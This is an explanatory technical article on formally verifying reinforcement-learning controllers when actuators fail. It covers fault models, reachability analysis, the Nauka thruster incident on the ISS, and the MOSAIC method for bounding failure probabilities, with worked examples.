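# Verifying Reinforcement Learning Controllers under Actuator Faults

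## What does it mean to verify a learned controller whose actuators can fail?

A controller is the part of a machine that commands its motors, valves or thrusters many times a second. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations that describe the machine. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces them by trial and error, usually as neural networks whose weights nobody can read as a set of rules. Verifying such a controller means establishing, by mathematics or systematic testing, that the machine stays out of dangerous states while the controller runs it.

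Verification is harder when the actuators, the components that turn commands into physical force, can stick, weaken or stop, because the machine may then do the wrong thing even when the controller issues the right command. A fault is a malfunction of an actuator. A failure occurs when the whole system enters a state that its engineers have declared unsafe. Many faults don't lead to a failure, and the system can also fail while every actuator is working properly.

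### The closed loop

The cart-pole is the usual small example. A pole stands on a cart, held only by a free joint, and the controller has to keep it upright by moving the cart along a track. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, an open-source library of test problems for reinforcement learning, documents the common version. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two commands, which push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each run, or episode, starts with all four state values drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps, or 200 in the older version.

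At each time step, sensors measure the state, and the policy (the learned rule) maps that state to a command. The actuator, here whatever drives the cart, turns the command into a force. The plant (the cart and pole, and the physics that govern them) then moves to its next state, and the loop repeats.

The plant obeys x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u the action and x′ the next state. The policy supplies u = π(x), so x′ = f(x, π(x)). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call this the closed-loop map. The loop is closed because each command affects the state on which the next command depends. The formula holds only if the plant receives exactly π(x), which it does not when an actuator is faulty.

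### What training optimises

After every step, the learning algorithm receives a number called the reward. In the cart-pole, it is +1 for each step taken. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes one classic method, Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates of the return that each action in each state will lead to. After a step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward received plus its highest estimate for the next state. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. A table cannot hold an entry for every state of a continuous system, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it does not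 require the equations of the plant, but it does not yield an argument for safety.

The expected return is an average, so it can look good even when some episodes go badly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a simple example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. A policy runs for 100 episodes with a limit of 25 on its average "cost", a count of undesirable behaviour. Ninety episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

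The same thing happens on the cart-pole, where the reward is given for exactly the behaviour that safety requires. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined six policies with near-maximal return, all of them decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. Their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps. König and colleagues also found episodes in which two of the policies broke the safety limits, though the missing proofs do not show that the other four are dangerous. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

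### A requirement with a horizon

Safety can be checked once someone fixes the starting states, the unsafe states and the horizon, which is the number of steps the claim covers. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the requirement using reachable sets. The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop can be in after t steps from any permitted start. The system satisfies the "avoid" property if no reachable set from step 0 to step T contains an unsafe state. The paper pairs this with a "reach" property, which requires every run to arrive in a goal region by step T.

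For the cart-pole, König and colleagues checked each policy from the whole box of starting states, against limits on position and angle, over a horizon of 200 steps. Whether a policy passes can depend on the horizon. All six of their policies pass a 10-step check, the length an earlier study of tree policies used, but two of them later break the limits.

### Four kinds of answer

In the strongest sense, verifying a controller means proving that no starting state in a given region leads to failure within the horizon. Such a proof covers infinitely many starting states, which testing cannot do, but it applies to a mathematical model of the plant rather than the plant itself.

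When faults occur at random, a yes-or-no answer is often of little use, because a long enough run of faults will make almost any controller fail. Verification can instead compute an upper bound on the probability of failure. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) bound the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps, taking the worst case over a region of starting states. A bound of 0.02 means that this worst-case probability is at most 0.02, but it could be far lower, such as 0.0001.

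A statistical estimate comes from running episodes and counting failures. It needs no equations, only a simulator or a machine, but it takes many episodes when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. Even then, a policy that fails at exactly the rate ε has about a 37% chance of completing 1/ε episodes without a failure. With one of the paper's policies, trained for 300,000 episodes, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The estimate also holds only for the mix of starting states and faults that the testers sampled.

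The last kind of answer is a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in failure. It proves that the requirement is false but does not show how often failures occur. A search that finds no counterexample does not establish whether the requirement holds. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise divides methods mainly into sampling methods, which include falsification (the search for counterexamples) and the estimation of failure probabilities, and formal methods, which include reachability analysis.

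*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) tried to prove the closed-loop safety of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are among the most popular benchmarks for verification tools. The attempt instead revealed many near mid-air collisions, even though the model assumed ideal sensors and manoeuvring.

### Sound, complete and over-approximate

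A verifier cannot check infinitely many starting states one by one, so it computes how whole sets of states evolve under the control loop. The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so the verifier computes a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. This over-approximation includes every state the system can reach and possibly some it cannot.

A toy cart sits on a line at a position x between 0 and 1. The policy commands a move of −x², so the next position is x − x². The next position must never exceed 0.8, and it never does, since x − x² always lies between 0 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to handle sets, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It puts x between 0 and 1, the command between −1 and 0, and their sum between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.8, so the check can't prove that the requirement holds.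 The cart can't reach 1, because x would have to be 1 in the position and 0 in the command. Landers and Doryab attribute this kind of error to intervals ignoring the dependence of one quantity on another.

We can now cut the starting region in two, a step called refinement. The sum lies between −0.25 and 0.5 for x between 0 and 0.5, and between −0.5 and 0.75 for x between 0.5 and 1. Both ranges stay below 0.8, which proves the requirement for every starting point.

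A method is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system. The interval method is sound because its sets contain every true behaviour. When a sound method bounds a probability of failure, the bound may be too high but never too low. A method is complete if it always reaches a definite verdict, so it eventually proves every true requirement. The interval method without refinement is incomplete, as the toy cart shows. Li and colleagues' verifier can accordingly return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified". In König and colleagues' tool, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm caused by over-approximation.

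Akinwande and colleagues describe how current network verifiers recover completeness by branch-and-bound, a systematic form of the same cutting. The verifier splits the input region, or splits on whether a particular neuron is on or off, and computes bounds for each piece. It stops when every piece has passed or one yields a counterexample. This can take a long time because the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

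### One decision or a whole run

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort the field by paradigm (formal or probabilistic), strength of guarantee, and temporal scope. Temporal scope matters most for actuators. It separates step-wise checks of a single decision from multi-step checks of whole runs.

The survey's step-wise example is a robot that uses laser range readings to choose between forward, left and right, with an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier checks whether any reading within a small distance of the true one makes the network choose forward. To do this, it can over-approximate the network's possible outputs and compare them with the unsafe ones. The decision is safe for all of these readings if the two sets don't overlap, and unsafe for all of them if the outputs lie entirely inside the unsafe set. If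 the sets partly overlap, the verifier has to refine its approximation before it can decide. The check needs no model of the robot's motion, so tools built for image classifiers work with little change. Most of the available tools are step-wise, and only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step.

Multi-step verification checks whether any run of the same robot, from a set of starting positions, ever reaches a collision. It needs a model of the plant and far more computation. Landers and Doryab note that checking t consecutive uses of a network with n nodes is effectively like checking one network with t·n nodes, which raises the worst-case effort from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n). The computed sets of reachable states can also be larger than the true ones. On the cart-pole, König and colleagues measured a median excess of at most 0.02% of a set's width per step. Even this small excess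 adds up over many steps, because a set that slightly overlaps a neighbouring region of the policy must also be followed under a second command.

The heavy computation is hard to avoid because, as Marzari and colleagues observe, a policy can be robust at each step taken alone and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

### Where an actuator fault enters

Actuator faults further strengthen the case for multi-step checks. A step-wise check uses only the network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, so its result is the same whether or not the motor works. Suppose the toy cart's motor fails. The policy still commands −x², but the next position is now x, so every start above 0.8 violates the requirement. Only a check that tracks the plant's state can detect this violation, because the network's output is still correct and the fault affects only the executed action.

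Models of faulty systems distinguish the commanded action from the action the actuator applies. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey of spacecraft control, uses separate symbols for commanded and applied torque. Bacci and Parker place a fault model between the policy and the environment, which can, for example, make a command execute twice in one step with some probability.

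Faulty sensors break the loop at a different point. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of tasks for testing robustness, write out both cases. An observation disruptor, D_s, alters the state before the policy receives it. An action disruptor, D_a, alters the action before the plant receives it. Leaving out randomness, the two loops are:

- perturbed observation: x′ = f(x, π(D_s(x)))
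- actuator fault: x′ = f(x, D_a(π(x)))

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a more recent library, also classifies disruptions by where they enter the loop. It includes delay on both sides of the loop, as late commands and late observations.

Robustness to sensor errors does not guarantee robustness to actuator faults. A sensor error can make a cart-pole policy push in the wrong direction, but the cart still receives a full push left or right. A dead motor delivers no push, which the policy could never have chosen, so a proof that covers every possible sensor error may not cover a dead motor. Unlike a sensor error, an actuator fault leaves the policy's observations accurate, so the policy may be able to correct the fault's effects. But many verification methods, including Bacci and Parker's, assume a memoryless policy, whose command depends only on the current state. Such a policy has no record that its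 last command failed, and it will issue the same command again in the same state.

Mathematically, the fault can be treated as part of the plant, because f(x, D_a(u)) is still a function of state and command, so closed-loop verifiers can in principle handle actuator faults without a new theory. But the requirement must now specify which faults it covers. If engineers can state only a range, such as a motor that delivers between 60% and 100% of the commanded force, the natural claim is that no combination of starting state and fault in that range leads to failure within the horizon. If they also know how often faults occur, they can ask for the probability of failure.

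## How is an actuator fault written down as a model?

A fault model is a rule that turns the policy's command u into the executed action v. For a healthy actuator, v = u. The plant then moves to x′ = f(x, v). The table lists the common rules for faulty actuators. In the table, t is the time step, and the actuator can produce any action between −M and M.

| Fault | Executed action | What is unknown |
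|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness | v(t) = λu(t) | λ, between 0 and 1 |
| Stuck at a value | v(t) = c | c, between −M and M |
| Stuck at full deflection | v(t) = M or −M | which end |
| No force | v(t) = 0 | nothing |
| Delay | v(t) = u(t − d) | d, in time steps |
| Dropped command | v(t) = 0 or v(t) = v(t − 1) | when drops occur |
| Added bias | v(t) = u(t) + b | b |
| Loss of control authority | any v(t) between −M and M | v(t) at every step |

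### Weak, stuck and biased actuators

The physical meaning of λ depends on what the command represents. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint of a simulated robot a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply its command by that value. If the command is a torque, a joint with zero health produces no torque and goes limp. On their four-legged Go2 robot, however, the command is an offset from a default joint position. Zero health removes the offset, so the joint's target is the default position and the joint holds it, which is closer to the behavior of a stuck actuator than a dead one.

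*FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot that also handles objects, models weakened motors and locked joints as separate faults. A weakened motor delivers a fraction of its torque. A locked joint accepts only target positions within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed point.

In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) write the position of a stuck control surface on a small uncrewed aircraft as a fraction of its limit, from −1 to 1, with full deflection at either end. They also had to change the aircraft model. One command drives both ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, so a model of the healthy aircraft needs only one aileron angle. When one aileron sticks, the two angles differ and the aircraft also pitches, an effect the healthy model can leave out.

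*Evaluating the Effects of Control Surfaces Failure on the GTM* (2019), a study of a scaled-down airliner, treats a jam as a special case of a restricted range. Damage, ice or a loss of hydraulic power gives a control surface new lower and upper limits, and the surface is jammed when the two limits are equal. The study also lists surfaces that move too slowly. A rule for this fault has to limit the change from v(t − 1) to v(t), rather than v(t) itself.

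A single formula can cover several of these faults. Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation*, use v = (1 − e)u + e·c for the valves of a 6,500-kilogram hydraulic robot:

- If e = 0, the valve is healthy.
- If e = 1, the valve ignores the command. It is stuck at c, or receives no signal if c = 0.
- If e lies between 0 and 1, the valve is weakened, and a nonzero c adds a disturbance.

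This formula can't express a pure bias if c is constant, because the added term disappears when e = 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* gives a version that can, v = (1 − e)u + b, with a separate e and b for each of a spacecraft's three axes.

Faults can also develop gradually. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) lets e grow as 1 − exp(−γt), where t is now the time in seconds since the fault began. If c = 0, the remaining effectiveness is exp(−γt). With γ = 0.1 per second, an actuator loses half its force in about seven seconds.

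### Late and lost commands

Engineers have to decide what an actuator does when a command fails to arrive. Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) test car software in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* and model a lost signal as "0 or undefined", but a verifier can't compute with an undefined action. *Simultaneous Estimation of State and Packet-Loss Occurrences in Networked Control Systems* (2020) describes the zero strategy, in which the actuator produces nothing until the next command arrives. The alternative is hold-input, in which the actuator repeats its last action. A thruster that is firing when a command is lost would shut off under the zero strategy and keep firing under hold-input. Li, Li and Zhang (2020) say in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* that hold-input is much harder to compute with but better in most cases.

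Delay and hold-input also enlarge the verification problem. The next state no longer depends only on the current state and command, so the verifier must add past commands to the state. The cart-pole has four state variables, but with a three-step delay it needs seven, because at every step three commands have been issued but not yet applied.

### Loss of control authority

An actuator may also move through its whole range without obeying the controller at all. In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022), Bouvier and Ornik study this fault for machines with several actuators. They split the actions into those the controller still commands, u, and those it has lost, w. The plant then obeys

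ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B and C describe the effects of the two groups of actuators. Every component of w can take any value between −1 and 1 at any moment, the same range as the components of u.

Standard control theory handles this fault poorly because robust control is designed for disturbances much smaller than the controls, and adaptive control needs unknown quantities to change slowly enough to estimate. Bouvier and Ornik instead treat the lost actuators as an opponent in a game. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear plants and estimates the extra control energy needed to counter the lost inputs.

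A weak, stuck, late or lost command still produces an action within the actuator's range, so a proof that holds for every possible w covers all of those faults on the same actuators. But Bouvier and Ornik assume that sensors measure w in real time and that the controller can react to it, so their results don't apply to a policy that never receives those measurements. The controller also needs other actuators to counteract the faulty ones. The cart-pole has only one actuator, and if it pushes steadily in one direction, the pole falls whatever the policy commands.

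Papers use "loss of control authority" for different faults. Marquis and Farhood use it for a control surface stuck at a fixed angle, which is a much milder fault.

Bouvier and Ornik's motivating case took place on July 29, 2021, about three hours after the Russian module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. According to NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021), flight controllers noticed Nauka's thrusters firing and moving the station out of its orientation. *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) reports that a brief software failure had triggered a mistaken command to fire the engines. Controllers couldn't turn the engines off because the command link through the station was not yet working and the next pass over Russian ground stations was about 70 minutes away.

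The controllers fired thrusters on another module, Zvezda, against Nauka's, and then switched to those of a docked cargo ship, which had more force and better leverage. The episode lasted 47 minutes, according to DW's *Russian space lab pushes ISS off course* (2021). Bouvier and Ornik write that the counter-firing continued until Nauka ran out of fuel. NASA first reported that the station had turned 45 degrees, then revised the total to about 540.

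Nauka's thrusters still worked, but the station's control system no longer controlled them. *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2024) therefore classifies the event as a partial loss of control authority. The outcome depended on whether the remaining thrusters could overpower the uncontrolled ones, and Bouvier and Ornik derive a general test of this kind for linear systems.

### Duration and knowledge

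The formulas in the table don't specify how long a fault lasts. A fault may affect a single step, come and go in bursts, or be permanent. Engineers may know how often it occurs, or only the range of values it can take. The fault's duration and what is known about it determine what the verifier has to compute.

If a fault occurs at each step independently with probability p, the verifier can compute the probabilities for the next step from the plant's state alone. For intermittent faults, the model also needs a variable that records whether the actuator is currently working. Suppose a healthy actuator breaks with probability 0.025 per step and a broken one recovers with probability 0.1. In the long run it is broken 20% of the time, the same as with independent faults at p = 0.2. But its outages last 10 steps on average, compared with 1.25 for independent faults, and ten missed pushes in a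 row may well topple a pole that would stay up after one.

Bursts of lost commands can also change which controller is better. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) simulated a pendulum controlled over a wireless link. A controller designed for bursts did best over all the samples, but one designed for independent losses had the lowest average cost over a subset of 99.95% of them, which excluded a burst of 16 lost commands.

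In a permanent fault, the actuator breaks and never recovers, so the risk builds up over the horizon. An actuator that breaks with probability 0.001 per step has about an 18% chance of breaking within 200 steps. The verifier has to combine the chance of a break at each step with what happens afterwards.

If engineers know only a range for the fault's severity, the proof has to cover every value in that range, and the result can depend on whether the severity can change during the run. Suppose a cart starts at position 0. The policy commands a move of +1 when the position is 0 or less and −1 when it is positive, and the actuator delivers a fraction λ of each move, where λ is between 0.6 and 1. If λ is constant, the cart moves out by λ and back by λ, so it never goes below 0. If λ can vary, the cart can move out by 0.6 and back by 1, reaching −0.4. A requirement that the cart stay above −0.1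 therefore holds for every constant fault in the range but not for every varying one.

Interval arithmetic can't distinguish a constant fault from one that changes between moves, because it doesn't track that a constant fault gives both moves the same λ. It may therefore fail to prove a requirement that holds for constant faults. But a proof for constant faults does not cover a motor that weakens halfway through a run. Zhang and colleagues keep each joint's health fixed within an episode by default, although one of their case studies introduces the fault after 1.5 seconds.

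The policy may also receive information about the fault. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* distinguishes policies that observe only the state or its history from policies that also receive an estimate of the fault. Marquis and Farhood give their policy the exact fault. Zhang and colleagues train a second network to estimate each joint's health from the last ten steps of observations and actions. The closed loop used to verify such a controller must include the second network and its ten-step record.

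### Bacci and Parker's probabilistic fault model

Bacci and Parker's method, MOSAIC, assumes a finite set of commands, such as left and right. Their fault model, written F here, assigns each command a probability distribution over sequences of zero or more actions. When the policy issues a command a, a sequence is drawn from F(a), and the plant carries out the whole sequence in order within one time step.

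Bacci and Parker give two examples. In the first, the command fails to execute with probability p:

- With probability p the sequence is empty, so x′ = x.
- With probability 1 − p the sequence is ⟨a⟩, so x′ = f(x, a).

The second is the sticky action, which executes twice with probability p:

- With probability p the sequence is ⟨a, a⟩, so x′ = f(f(x, a), a).
- With probability 1 − p the sequence is ⟨a⟩, so x′ = f(x, a).

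Their experiments use only sticky actions, with p = 0.2, so about 89% of ten-step runs contain at least one fault. F depends only on the current command, so each step's fault is independent of earlier ones.

### Sticky actions in Atari games

The name comes from research on video games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tried to stop learning programs from memorising Atari games, which always respond in the same way to the same inputs. One program, the Brute, exploited this by searching for a good sequence of moves and replaying it. To prevent this, the researchers made the game repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one with probability 0.25. The Brute's score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while that of DQN, a neural-network learner, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Hausknecht and Stone had tested the same kind of forced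 repetition in 2015.

Bacci and Parker's rule differs from the Atari rule. If a policy switches from left to right, the Atari rule may push left once more, whereas Bacci and Parker's may push right twice. If the policy keeps commanding left, the Atari rule changes nothing, but Bacci and Parker's can still add extra leftward steps.

For a real machine, the Atari rule is the same as a dropped command with hold-input, v(t) = v(t − 1). It also resembles a random delay. If the policy keeps repeating a new command, that command takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late about 19% of the time, and two steps late about 5% of the time. Unlike a system with a true delay, the game does not queue the dropped command, so the policy can choose a different one before it takes effect.

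### What the two faults mean physically

A cart without a pole illustrates how the faults in Bacci and Parker's examples affect a moving object. Suppose the cart moves at 1 metre per second, a push accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, and each time step lasts 0.02 seconds. The simulation updates the cart's position using its speed at the start of the step.

| What happens in one time step | Distance moved | Speed afterwards |
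|---|---|---|
| Normal push | 0.020 m | 1.2 m/s |
| Unexecuted command (empty sequence) | 0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Motor delivers no force | 0.020 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Sticky action (two pushes in sequence) | 0.044 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Push of double force | 0.020 m | 1.4 m/s |

If the empty sequence models an unexecuted command, the entire state stays unchanged for that step. The cart stops for one step and then continues at its old speed, and a falling pole pauses in mid-air. With a real dead motor, the cart would keep rolling and the pole would keep falling. The empty sequence is accurate only for plants that move solely on command, such as the earlier toy cart, whose position changed by exactly the commanded amount.

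With a memoryless deterministic policy, faults modeled this way can only delay a failure, which is a serious problem for verification. After a pause, the policy issues the same command again, so the run passes through the same states as a fault-free run, only later. If the fault-free run is safe for k steps, every run with unexecuted commands is also safe for k steps, for any p. At p = 1 the motor never works, yet the pole stays at its starting angle forever and the probability of failure is zero.

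A sticky action has the opposite effect on time, because it fits two steps of motion into one. It moves the system a different distance than a push of double force, as the table shows. On the cart-pole, gravity also acts on the pole for two steps under a sticky action but for only one under a doubled force. The closest physical equivalent is therefore a controller that misses an update, not a motor that pushes too hard. The motor applies the same command for two control periods. In that reading, ten steps of the model at p = 0.2 last 12 control periods on average and could last 20.

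Sticky actions also leave a small gap in the safety check. The model tests for failure only after the whole sequence, so it would miss a cart that crossed a limit after the first push and came back after the second. One can close this gap by defining f so that a failed plant stays failed.

### Adding a zero-force action

We can fix the model of an unexecuted command within Bacci and Parker's definitions by adding an action called "coast" to the plant, where f(x, coast) is the motion under gravity and momentum with no push. The policy never selects this action, but the fault model replaces the command with ⟨coast⟩, rather than the empty sequence, with probability p. The next state is f(x, coast) with probability p and f(x, a) with probability 1 − p, so the pole keeps falling when the motor fails.

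The same approach handles a weakened motor. Bacci and Parker's sequences can contain only actions from the finite set, so a cart-pole model whose only actions are full pushes left and right cannot represent a push at 60% of normal force. Adding "60% left" and "60% right" to the set covers one value of λ, but not a continuous range.

Action sequences can also model permanent faults, which require remembering that the motor has broken. We can add a state variable that records whether the motor works, and an action "break" that sets it to broken without taking any time. Once the motor is broken, every push has the same effect as "coast". The fault model returns ⟨break, a⟩ with a small probability q and ⟨a⟩ otherwise. The draws are still independent, but the first "break" disables the motor for the rest of the run. Adding a "repair" action with its own probability would turn this into the intermittent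 fault described earlier.

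## How can the probability of failure be bounded for a whole region of starting states?

If a fault model gives the probability of each fault, we can calculate the exact probability of failure from one starting state. A region is harder because it contains infinitely many starting states, and calculating the probability for some of them doesn't bound it for the rest. Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC (Model Safe Intelligent Control) groups states into boxes, builds a finite model of how the closed loop moves from box to box, and computes an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for every state in a starting box.

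The method needs a known, deterministic model of the plant, a finite set of commands, and a policy that always issues the same command in the same state. All the randomness comes from the fault model.

### The exact probability for one state

In one example, a point is at position x on a line. The policy moves it left by 1 if x is at least 0, and right by 1 otherwise. Each action sticks with probability 0.2, in which case it executes twice and the point moves by 2. Positions below −1.5 or at least 1.5 are unsafe. The horizon is two steps.

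From x = 0.25, the policy commands left. With probability 0.2 the action sticks and the point lands on −1.75, which is unsafe. Otherwise it lands on −0.75, where the policy commands right, and the second step takes it to 0.25 or 1.25. Both are safe, so the probability of failure is 0.2.

From x = 0.75, the first step leads to −0.25, or to −1.25 if the action sticks. Both are safe. From −0.25, the policy commands a move right, and a sticky action takes the point to 1.75, which is unsafe. From −1.25, even a sticky action only takes it to 0.75. The probability of failure is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

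Bacci and Parker describe the closed loop as a discrete-time Markov process, which means that it moves in steps and that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The state is continuous, but each state has only finitely many possible successors. Let P(x, k) be the probability of failure within k steps from state x:

- If x is unsafe, P(x, k) = 1.
- If x is safe and k = 0, P(x, k) = 0.
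- Otherwise, P(x, k) = Σ F(π(x))(w) · P(f(x, w), k − 1).

The sum runs over the action sequences w that the fault model F allows for the command π(x). The probability of w is F(π(x))(w), and f(x, w) is the state after the plant carries out w from state x. With sticky actions the sum has two terms, so the number of runs at most doubles with each step. Seven steps give at most 128 runs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

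Engineers may want to know the highest value of P in a region, or which starting states have a P below some acceptable threshold. MOSAIC gives sound answers to both: an upper bound on the highest P, and a set that contains only acceptable starting states but may leave some out.

### Replacing states with boxes

A box has one interval for each state variable, so a box for the cart-pole has four. The line needs only one, such as [0, 1), which includes 0 but not 1.

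Many methods for random systems divide the whole state space into cells in advance. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that applying one input in one cell can then lead to several cells. Such methods must calculate the probability of each transition, or lower and upper bounds on it.

MOSAIC creates its boxes as it goes. Since the plant is deterministic, each action sequence takes a box to a single new box, and the probability of that transition comes directly from the fault model. The probabilities are therefore exact, so any error comes from the boxes.

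### Finding the policy's command in a box

MOSAIC must determine which command the network issues in a box before it can move the box. When there are finitely many states, a verifier can build its model from a specific policy one state at a time, as in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). A box contains infinitely many states, so MOSAIC has to analyse the network itself.

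For each action a, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses a and positive where it doesn't. With two actions, we could get such an output by subtracting the network's score for a from its score for the other action. MOSAIC then uses a form of branch-and-bound:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the new layer's output over the box.
2. If the upper bound is below zero, the network chooses a everywhere in the box.
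3. If the lower bound is above zero, the network chooses a nowhere in the box.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half across its widest dimension and repeat the process for each half.

To bound the output, Bacci and Parker use Planet, a method that Ehlers published in 2017. The network consists of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. If the input to a unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, Planet replaces the unit's exact behaviour with three inequalities for an input x and output y:

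y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For inputs between −1 and 3, the last inequality becomes y ≤ 0.75(x + 1). At x = 0 it allows outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Cutting the box reduces this error by narrowing the range of inputs to each unit.

Repeated halving may never find the exact place where the command changes. In the box [−0.5, 0.75), the policy on the line switches from right to left at 0, two-fifths of the way across. Halving never lands exactly on two-fifths, so a small undecided piece always remains, about 0.001 wide after ten halvings. The search therefore has to stop at a set precision, and the verifier must follow each undecided piece under both commands for the bound to hold.

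The same problem takes more computation in higher dimensions. On the line, the command changes at a single point, but on the cart-pole it changes across a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. Halving the width of the boxes along that surface can multiply their number by eight. The newer network verifiers that Marzari and colleagues survey compute tighter bounds, so larger boxes might not need to be split.

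MOSAIC saves some of this work by analysing only the part of a new box that earlier boxes don't cover. It stores the boxes in an R*-tree, an index that finds overlapping regions quickly.

### Moving a box

Once the command is known, interval arithmetic gives the new box. On the line, a normal left action takes [0, 1) to [−1, 0), and a sticky one takes it to [−2, −1). These boxes contain exactly the positions the point can reach. For the pendulum and the cart-pole, the new box usually also contains some states the plant can't reach.

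Bacci and Parker describe this step as computing the successors of the box's corners, but for some equations the corners don't give the full range of successors. For example, the cosine of an angle between −0.1 and 0.1 radians is about 0.995 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle, so sound interval arithmetic has to include 1.

### The finite model

MOSAIC starts from the initial boxes and repeatedly cuts and moves them until it reaches the horizon. As soon as a box contains any unsafe state, MOSAIC stops following it and treats the whole box as failed.

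The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, choices and probabilistic transitions. Each box is a state, and each piece the policy divides it into is a choice. A choice in an MDP usually represents a controller's decision, but here the policy has already fixed every command, so the choice represents the verifier's uncertainty about which piece contains the real state.

Let B(X, k) be the bound for box X over k steps. It follows the same pattern as P:

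- If X contains an unsafe state, B(X, k) = 1.
- If X contains no unsafe state and k = 0, B(X, k) = 0.
- Otherwise, compute Σ F(a)(w) · B(Y, k − 1) for each piece of X, where a is the policy's command in that piece and Y is the box that the sequence w leads to. B(X, k) is the highest of these sums.

Bacci and Parker compute this maximum with PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models.

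### Why the bound is never too low

Bacci and Parker prove by induction on the number of steps, starting from zero, that P(x, k) is at most B(X, k) for every state x in a box X.

With zero steps, P and B can only be 0 or 1. If x is unsafe, X contains an unsafe state, so both are 1. If x is safe, P is 0 and B can't be lower.

Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps. If X contains an unsafe state, B(X, k) is 1, and no probability can be higher. Otherwise, x lies in one of the pieces of X. The policy issues the same command throughout that piece, so the same action sequences can follow from every state in it, with the same probabilities. For each sequence, the new state lies inside the new box, so its probability of failure over the remaining steps is at most the new box's bound. When these are added up over all the sequences, P(x, k) is at most the sum for the piece that contains x.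 B(X, k) is the highest sum over all the pieces, so it is at least P(x, k).

Bacci's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives a longer account of MOSAIC and also requires that the pieces do not overlap. Bacci argues that an overlap would make the model's probabilities incorrect and create unnecessary boxes. An overlap makes the probabilities incorrect only if the verifier adds up the overlapping pieces' probabilities. If each piece remains a separate choice, an overlap wastes time but leaves the bound valid, because an extra choice can't lower a maximum.

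### A two-step example

We can now bound the probability of failure for every starting point in [0, 1). The policy commands left everywhere in this box, so we only need to consider one command.

| Steps left | Box | Command | Normal action (0.8) | Sticky action (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 1) | left | [−1, 0), safe | [−2, −1), partly unsafe |
| 1 | [−1, 0) | right | [0, 1), safe | [1, 2), partly unsafe |

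Both partly unsafe boxes count as failed. With one step left, the bound for [−1, 0) is 0.2. The bound for [0, 1) with two steps left is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

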